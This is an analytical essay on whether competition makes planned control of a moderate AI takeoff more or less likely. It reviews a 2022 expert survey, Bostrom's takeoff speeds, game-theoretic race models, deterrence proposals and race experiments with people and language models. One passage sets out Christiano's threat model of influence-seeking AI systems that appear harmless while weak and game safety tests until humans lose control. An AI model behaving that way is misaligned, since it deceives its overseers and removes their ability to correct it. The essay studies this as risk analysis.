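# Controlled and uncontrolled moderate AI takeoff: whether competition makes planned control more or less likely

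## What separates controlled from uncontrolled moderate takeoff

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transformative or far superhuman ability. People who study the risks of advanced AI mostly sort takeoffs by length, because a longer takeoff leaves more time to test systems properly, pass laws, or persuade rivals to slow down once it has begun. A moderate takeoff lasts months to years, but less than a decade, with rapid progress and no sharp discontinuity. Institutions have some time to react, though perhaps not enough.

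How they use that time depends partly on competition. Companies and governments that hope to gain from advanced AI, or fear that a rival will have it first, have reasons to hurry, but also to prepare, because they can see the change coming. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) splits moderate takeoff in two on this basis for a survey of AI experts. In the controlled kind, rivals anticipate rapid change, pursue it for competitive advantage and plan efforts to control it. In the uncontrolled kind, equally rapid change spreads faster than people anticipated and society can hardly manage it. The distinction leaves open whether competition leads to planned control, and whether that control survives the competition.

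### Takeoff speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard classification in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, a machine radically more capable than people. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. To argue about which to expect, he used a simple ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, sets out as follows:

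rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow once machines reached human level, at first because their new abilities would attract interest and investment. Later, past a point he called crossover, the system would do most of the work of improving itself. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

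Competition adds optimization power because rivals bring their own money and researchers. A race can therefore shorten the takeoff as well as change how people behave during it.

The reading-group notes dispute the argument. They describe its most controversial step as the claim that, before crossover, effort would be high enough relative to difficulty to set off explosive growth or bring crossover close. One reader commented under the notes that effort on all sorts of projects rises all the time without any project coming to rival the rest of the world.

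Bostrom's takeoff speeds also differ in how much people could do in response. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020) on the blog Productivity Readers, humanity would have to rely on preparations it had already made in a fast takeoff. A moderate takeoff would leave people some ability to adapt and respond, but not enough to be confident in the response. The question of control is therefore most interesting in the moderate range, because institutions could learn from their mistakes over decades but could do nothing in a few hours.

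Takeoff can be described by more than its speed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) distinguishes a fast takeoff, in which capability climbs very rapidly, from a discontinuous one, in which it climbs much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted. A fast takeoff can still follow the earlier trend, and it can involve many developers with none far ahead. In principle, anyone could predict a continuous takeoff by extending the trend line.

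The trend line may be hard to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, describes a case in which capability grows quickly inside laboratories but spreads slowly into the economy. Outsiders would then learn little until a laboratory deployed its system. The laboratory's staff would anticipate a change that the public would not, so a definition that depends on whether people "anticipate" the change needs to specify which people.

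### What the two definitions contain

Kilian and colleagues treat both of their moderate conditions as continuous. In both, systems develop rapidly over less than a decade, with capability jumps that surprise people. In the uncontrolled condition, changes also spread faster than people anticipated, and the jumps are "extremely difficult for society to manage or understand".

In the controlled condition, which the paper labels "moderate competitive", rivals also anticipate radical changes and pursue them for competitive advantage, including in the lead-up to a conflict or in response to one. The paper describes this condition as "Unexpected capability jumps but control efforts are planned". The paper also links it to highly competitive, possibly geopolitical, race dynamics.

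The survey's draft definitions, *Definitions for Conditions*, link to a fuller picture of the uncontrolled kind in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.) The essay tells two stories, and the condition includes both, according to a note beside the link. Christiano wanted to replace the stock image of one powerful, malicious machine that surprises its makers and overpowers everybody.

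In his first story, trial and error works well for goals that people can easily measure over short periods, and badly for other goals. It is easier, for example, to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise somebody's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures come to pursue proxies that match what people care about less and less. A police force reduces complaints by suppressing them. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect. For a while people notice these problems and respond by improving the measures and adding restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair, and repairs depend on more trial and error aimed at measurable goals. There may never be a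 point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second story is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers search through huge numbers of possible behaviours and keep whatever scores well in training. An influence-seeking system has good reason to score well, since that is how it gets used. It would make itself useful and look harmless while it was weak, and a test for looking harmless would favour the systems best at passing it. Small failures might warn people, but Christiano argues that if people deal with these efficiently, they may never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to justify an expensive response. Eventually so much depends on automation that people could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off such a failure.

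These stories are reasoning, not evidence. Christiano gives no probabilities and concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. Even in these uncontrolled takeoffs, people try to control AI. They write restrictions, run tests and build what he calls immune systems against influence-seekers, and these efforts work until the AI outgrows them. The essay also includes competition, as a reason why braking does not last. Some states may "really put on the brakes", Christiano writes, but they "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He adds that he is scared "even if we have several years", which puts his stories within the moderate range.

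### The 2022 survey and its numbers

Kilian and colleagues wanted material for building scenarios, not a forecast. They used general morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each and examines the combinations. Their 14 dimensions included takeoff, race dynamics, timeline and international governance. They reported 47 conditions across these dimensions, although their appendix lists 46. A survey asked how likely each condition was and how large an impact it would have on society and security. It received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. They thought fewer people answered the impact questions because those questions required more speculation.

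The survey first targeted university research groups, AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), machine-learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, then recruited more widely through online alignment forums and existential-risk conferences. Respondents rated their own expertise as basic, intermediate or expert. The paper reports that those with basic knowledge rated conditions "somewhat haphazardly", with large swings between questions, and the headline averages seem to pool all three groups.

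The four takeoff conditions came out like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Takeoff condition | Length in the definition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or longer | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Moderate uncontrolled | Months or years, less than a decade | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moderate competitive (the controlled kind) | Many months to years, less than a decade | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |

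In the race dynamics dimension, respondents rated an AI arms race between countries the most likely condition, at 0.67. They rated its impact at 0.86, second only to fast takeoff in the survey. They rated international cooperation at 0.37 for likelihood and 0.13 for impact.

The tie at 0.55 shows little more than that respondents, on average, found neither kind of moderate takeoff more plausible than the other. The scores do not support reading it as a fifty-fifty chance that a moderate takeoff would be controlled. Respondents were told to judge each condition independently, and the four takeoff likelihoods add up to 1.88, whereas the probabilities of four exclusive and exhaustive outcomes would add up to 1. Dividing each score by 1.88 would give each moderate kind about 29 per cent, but that correction assumes that respondents treated the four conditions as exclusive, and the authors acknowledge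 that not everything in their framework is. The totals also vary between dimensions: the three timeline likelihoods add up to 1.51 and the four for race dynamics to 2.16.

The impact scores are harder still to interpret. The gap between 0.60 and 0.50 is small and comes from only 42 people. Respondents may have expected planned control to reduce the impact, or they may have expected less disruption from a change people had seen coming. The gap between competitive takeoff (0.50) and an arms race (0.86) is much larger, even though the definition of competitive takeoff mentions race dynamics and conflict. The mention of planned control may have reassured people, or the arms-race condition may have frightened them more, since its definition includes governments militarizing AI and a higher chance of war. The survey had no question that could distinguish between these explanations.

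### How the survey's dates compare with forecasts from late 2026

The survey also asked when AI able to do most of a person's cognitive tasks would arrive. Respondents rated 20 to 40 years most likely, at 0.66, compared with 0.43 for over 40 years and 0.42 for under 20. In the scenarios Kilian and colleagues built from the answers, that range is roughly 2042 to 2062.

Forecasts from late 2026 give far shorter timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before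 2028. That standard is more demanding than the survey's, so AI that met it by then would also have passed the survey's milestone, at least fourteen years before the start of the range that respondents rated most likely.

Their main evidence came from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4 per cent.

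They also cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, assuming that improvements in AI software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is about as long, running from full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in that scenario. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. All of these takeoffs are moderate by Bostrom's ranges.

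Estimates of the dates differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay published eight days after the AI Futures update, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

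The AI Futures forecast describes what happens without effective control. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a successful slowdown would not count against it. The size of the revision also matters for the survey's definitions, which put a takeoff that rivals anticipate and actively pursue in a different category from one that moves faster than specialists anticipated. Lifland and colleagues are professional AI forecasters, yet within a single quarter AI changed faster than their models predicted, so a takeoff can evidently have both features.

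### Where the distinction breaks down

The label changed during the project. *Definitions for Conditions* uses "Moderate (controlled/competitive)". The published paper drops "controlled" and keeps "competitive", but leaves the sentence about planned control efforts unchanged. "Controlled" still appears in one passage of the paper, which lists the possible transitions as "fast, moderate, controlled, uncontrolled, or slow".

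"Control" also has more than one meaning. In the framework as a whole, it covers technical safety, institutional safety and governance. In the discussion of the results, Kilian and colleagues write that a core aspect of competitive takeoff is "the control of resources and the militarization of technology". A government could have this second kind of control, for example by seizing every advanced chip in the country for its army, without having any safety rules. Planned control in the safety sense means limits, tests, pauses or rules that people decide on before a danger arrives.

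The confusion carries over into the four scenarios assembled from the scores. In the summary list, the second is "an accelerated, uncontrolled, moderate transition with multipolar diffusion", where multipolar means that leading companies in several countries are at rough parity. In the full description, titled *Accelerating Change*, the same scenario has a "moderate competitive transition".

The content of the scenario is also mixed. Technology accelerates faster than institutions or individuals can collectively manage, which is close to the definition of uncontrolled takeoff. Yet safety standards and governance are "in positive territory despite the geopolitical environment", which sounds like planned control. The scenario is reasonably coherent, since rivals can make rules while they race and still lose control. It fits both definitions because controlled takeoff is defined by what rivals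 intend and uncontrolled takeoff by what happens.

A more serious problem for judging the effect of competition is that the definition of competitive takeoff includes both competition and planned control. Respondents who expected rivals to see the change coming and race towards it without planning had no condition to choose, nor did those who expected careful planning without a race. A high score for this condition therefore cannot show that competition leads to planning.

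The same survey links competition to planned control in one definition and to weaker safety coordination in another. Under safety governance among AI companies, the "decrease" condition describes growing economic competition that reduces cooperation between the leading companies and harms safety coordination. Respondents rated the likelihood of this condition at 0.39, and that of a moderate increase in coordination at 0.54. In neither definition could respondents say whether they agreed with the link to competition.

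The later statistical work does not fix this problem. Kilian and colleagues formed scenarios by averaging the scores of separate conditions. In their own example, human-level general AI has a likelihood of 0.51 and competitive takeoff has a likelihood of 0.55, so the pair is given 0.53. This cannot be the probability that both happen, because that probability can be no higher than 0.51, the likelihood of the less likely condition.

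The survey analysis also grouped conditions whose scores were closely linked. An arms race landed in the same group as weak governance, declining safety standards, fast takeoff and uncontrolled moderate takeoff, while international cooperation landed with strong governance. This is weak expert support for the view that racing goes with loss of control, because the groups follow the impact scores almost perfectly. Every condition in the first group that has an impact score got at least 0.53, and none in the second got more than 0.56. Respondents who were only marking which futures alarmed them would have produced much the same split, without any opinion on what causes what. Competitive takeoff, the most relevant condition here, is not listed in either group.

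### Planning control and keeping it

The survey is still useful because it states the idea, but developing the idea further requires splitting controlled takeoff into two questions.

One factor is whether competition makes people plan control at all. It might encourage planning, because a competitor who expects rapid change has a reason to study what could go wrong, and because an accident could ruin the winner along with everyone else. It might also discourage planning, which takes time and staff that could go into winning. Researchers have used formal models of technology races to make predictions about this.

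The other question is whether people will still follow the plan when doing so requires sacrifice. People usually write safety rules while both the danger and the potential gains are still distant. Competitive pressure, the loss that a company, army or laboratory expects from moving more slowly than a rival, tends to be strongest later, when a rule requires someone to stop. Competition could easily lead to more plans while making each one less likely to last. A survey that measures only whether "control efforts are planned" would count that outcome as controlled.

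History is better evidence than the survey on both points. People have raced to develop atomic bombs, biological weapons, engineered insulin and vaccines, and from 2023 to 2026 AI companies and governments wrote safety rules while competing with one another. We need to establish four things about each case.

The first difference is what control people planned, and when. A limit counts as planned control only if someone proposed it before the danger arrived, so even a good rule improvised after an accident does not count. It also matters who made the plan, because only plans from the competitors themselves, rather than outsiders, can show that competition prompted planning.

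Control also depends on who could enforce it. A government with inspectors has different means of enforcement from a group of scientists with a shared promise, though either may depend on verification, which is a way for one party to check that another is keeping its word. Someone who doesn't know what enforcement was possible could easily blame competition for a failure that had more to do with nobody being in charge.

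Competition may have prompted the plan for control, weakened it, sped up the work that made it necessary, or made no difference. Records of what people said at the time are better evidence of its effect than the sequence of events alone, because a project can drop a safeguard for reasons unrelated to a rival. The pressure participants feel also depends on how close they believe the rival is, which they sometimes misjudge.

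The last criterion is whether the control held. This is informative only if keeping the control at some point required somebody to give up a lead, a sale or a weapon, since many rules survive because nobody has much reason to break them.

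## What race models say about competition and safety

Nearly all formal models of AI races assume that precautions take time, staff or computing power that a developer could use to go faster. A developer in a close race then has a reason to cut them, and so do its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one company reducing its safety testing to release sooner, and the others matching the cut to keep their place. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and about the same positions as before. Researchers call this a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others might.

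The models also show when developers stop cutting back on safety. For example, a team with a big enough lead can be careful without falling behind, and two firms that can see each other's progress can sometimes hold each other to a slower pace.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model, cited by many later papers, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Once a team has won, the outcome depends only on its safety level, which is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.3, there is a 30 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

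Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It compares two options:

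- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. Its own success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is s − Δ.
- If it holds back, the leader wins, and the leader's AI works with probability s. That success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower undercuts when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would like as much safety as possible, since it prefers success to disaster, but anything above Δ/e gives the follower a reason to undercut. So:

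leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with the brief explanation that the second team's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk. Some examples:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

With enmity 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would drop all its precautions for any chance of winning. The leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead. Now suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader has a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3 to win, and winning that way is worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, also 0.3, so the follower has no reason to undercut the leader. Once the lead is at least as large as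 the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

The teams choose their safety levels once, so the model can't directly show a team making a plan and later abandoning it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result by reducing their safety in small steps in response to each other. To the teams, this would look like a safety plan gradually weakening.

### More rivals, more information

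In the full model the teams' capabilities are random, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 5, a team that drops every precaution gains only a fifth of the distance between the weakest and the strongest possible team. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

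| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Own only | Everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The paper's abstract is only partly right that information increases the danger. Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands expects to gain little from a small cut in safety. But when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only about itself.

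More teams usually means more danger too. The exception, shown in the last two rows, is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Later work gives more support to openness. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled states racing for a powerful military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. The model showed that public information was still usually less risky than private information, and that races were usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increased the chance of victory.

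Economists who model AI companies agree that having more competitors makes AI development less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the chance of catastrophe rises.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed and risk of a takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins every company. In the model, two racing companies take about 28 months to complete the takeoff, with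 a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance, and four or five take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three racing companies would choose that speed, so these figures are not forecasts. The differences between cases are more informative than the figures for any one case, but those differences also depend on the starting figures.

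### Slowing down with a lead

The formula Δ/e also supports the simplest argument that competition and control can coexist, which is that a team that is ahead can use its lead to take precautions and still win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2026 for slowing down without giving up the lead.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modeled when states would deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and close behind the leader, it deploys the technology without waiting to make it safer. A leader that used its whole lead to work on safety could therefore let a very hostile rival get close enough to do this.

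Leads also shrink while the leader waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide at every moment how fast to advance. Safety research advances separately at a steady, slower rate, and the danger begins once the more capable firm gets ahead of it. In the pattern called pacing, the leader slows or pauses while the follower runs at full speed until it catches up. Both then advance only as fast as safety research allows.

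Slowing down to improve safety means the leader gives up its lead, which makes sense only if it expects the follower to slow down once it catches up. In one example, a leader with a small lead can race immediately or slow down until its rival, which never slows down, catches up. Racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's initial profit and slowing down is worth 0.3396, so a profit-maximising firm races, although the difference is only about 1.5 per cent. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races even against a rival that would have slowed down after catching up.

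Gan gets a similar result for a company that slows down alone. When one of three companies cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three made the same cut, the chance would fall to 6 per cent, so the lone company achieves about 27 per cent of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

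In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work. Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down a little if the prize is large compared with what each company would keep anyway, but speed up if it is small. We don't know which case describes the real industry, so a company that slows down alone can't count on others following.

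### Agreeing to slow down

Rivals who would all suffer from a disaster have a reason to make a deal. Fudenberg and Koh work out when two selfish firms could keep one without any government. The answer depends on the danger of racing, measured as a rate of disaster, compared with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, either firm would gain by racing, so a slow pace can't last. Above 1, a leader would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that always races, so permanent all-out racing is no longer stable.

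Between the two thresholds, both firms do better if both slow down, but each will race if it expects the other to. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disputes the common description of the AI race as a game in which racing is always the best individual choice. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this objection some support, since between the thresholds a firm does best to slow down if the other does.

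In the simplest version of this model, where the danger is constant once the firms outrun safety research, more rivalry (a higher β) lowers the first threshold and leaves the second unchanged. When each firm's progress mostly takes profit from the other, advancing together earns them little, so they give up less by agreeing to go slowly. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that enmity always increases the risk, but the teams in their model couldn't react to one another over time.

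Secrecy makes a deal harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's AI only when the rival releases it, some time after developing it. A cheating firm can race during the delay and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival then races in response. At moderate levels of danger, the deal holds only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten it. Visible progress therefore helps rivals keep an agreement, but it can make things worse for rivals in a close race who have no agreement.

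A leader can also offer a laggard something in return for restraint. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard promises not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The deal needs no outside enforcer. But when being first is very valuable, it prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

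A binding agreement could make the takeoff much safer. In Gan's model, a rule that every company put only 0.06 per cent of its computing power into capability research stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69, which is still moderate, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. It is hard to imagine any company accepting that limit. A more modest rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

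### Customers, courts and insurers

Companies may also take precautions because accidents cost them money. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield make this argument in a 2019 paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers avoid products they don't trust, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators punish violations. The paper also argues that competition could outweigh these incentives unless companies cooperate.

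Some race models include penalties for skipping safety precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who skip them risk being found out in every round. If they are found out, nobody adopts their unsafe product and they earn nothing from it, so skipping precautions is less attractive when discovery is likely.

This works best for harms that are visible and happen often enough for customers to learn from them. A catastrophe is different because it harms everyone. Suppose a company believes that a disaster has probability p, and would cause it a loss of D, whether it or a rival builds the technology first. Its expected loss is pD either way, so however large D is, only the prize for winning affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers in this position race as if there were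 no risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that, above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect achieving general AI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris summary that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The argument depends on p being the same whoever wins. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a shared disaster, but in their model it restrains the follower, who would have to take more risk than the leader to win. A shared danger can deter a company that believes its own entry makes the disaster more likely, but not one that thinks its rivals are at least as reckless, which I suspect competitors find easy to believe.

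Liability law is meant to make whoever causes harm pay for it, but no company can pay more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier AI companies to carry insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures before anything went wrong. Because every insured company would face similar demands, each would have less reason to fear falling behind competitors by meeting them. Foreign rivals could still escape these demands, and insurers have limited funds and almost no past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices.

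Another approach is to make losing the race less bad for developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study a commitment by AI developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. A company may mind a rival's success less if much of the money would go to causes it values, which would mean lower enmity in the model. In the two-team formula, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1.

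*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause premature releases, because moving first is an advantage, but can also lead firms to wait and learn from a rival's experience. This waiting slows releases without anyone planning control, but it only works if another firm goes first.

### Governments and deterrence

Rivalry between countries could bring in governments, which can merge projects, license developers or order everyone to stop. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their modelling that consolidation and a cautious public project can each improve outcomes in some circumstances.

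But a national project has foreign rivals, and governments may mind a foreign rival winning more than companies mind a competitor winning. Under the Armstrong formulas, five teams with enmity 0.5, μ at 5 and public capabilities have a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Merging them into two national teams reduces the chance to 10 per cent, but if enmity then rises to 1, it goes back up to 19 per cent.

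*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. It also notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

Governments that think clearly about their own interests might still hold back. A state that won a race to superintelligence would have to avoid a war with its frightened rival, keep control of the AI, and stop whoever commanded the AI from seizing power at home. If both governments took these dangers seriously, each would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. They could then solve much of the problem by verifying each other's restraint. Supporters of this view argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial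 AI. That seems doubtful for today's companies because, as Gan notes, they use the same chips for research and for serving customers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If the threat is credible, racing for dominance is no longer worthwhile.

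Deterrence works only if rivals notice a bid for dominance in time and agree on what counts as one. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before general AI arrives. Ambiguity is a serious problem for deterrence because a government could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one. The threat of attack also gives states a reason to hide their projects, and carrying it out could start a war.

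Deterrence also does nothing by itself to make AI safe. It keeps rivals close together, and in the two-team formula, safety is near zero when the lead is near zero. Two states could stop each other from pulling ahead and still advance with hardly any precautions, so they would need an agreement on safety as well.

### Testing the race on people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Pairs of participants played competing companies, and in every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned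 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but risked a setback that would make them lose all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

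Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that participants' general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The drop from 64 to 56 per cent is also uncertain, because the 10 per cent group was recruited later and had a different mix of nationalities. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

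The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen Unsafe. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effect was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but this was significant only in some versions of the analysis. The pattern reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

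Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people take more risks. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The results do suggest that people watch each other. If that holds for companies, the first one to break a safety commitment could do damage beyond its own risk-taking by leading others to follow.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. They also compared the results with an evolutionary model of the game, which at its main setting predicted 99, 98 and 2 per cent Unsafe play as the maximum risk rose. Unsafe play among the human participants did not drop nearly as sharply.

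The language models' choices are weak evidence about real AI races. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In races with more players, GPT-5-nano usually took more risks when it was behind, but it took more risks when it was ahead if the prompt described its company's executive as comfortable with risk.

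### The conditions that matter most

All these models assume that safety slows the work. Competitors have little reason to drop a precaution that also makes a product more reliable, or that takes almost no time or money. Where a precaution is burdensome, simply requiring more of it may reduce risk less than expected. In Gan's model, making each company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the companies responded by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Adding a common limit on research lowered it to 4 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources lowers the risk in a small market and raises it in a crowded one.

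The size of the lead determines how long the front-runner can delay without losing it. In the historical cases, people acted on the lead they believed they had. A large lead should help the leader keep to a safety plan, provided the leader knows how far ahead it is and the laggard isn't desperate enough to gamble.

Enmity should matter most between states at war or preparing for it, since they may see a rival's success as being as bad as an accident. Scientists competing for credit and companies competing for sales usually have more to gain from each other's success, so they should find it easier to keep to a limit even when it means losing first place.

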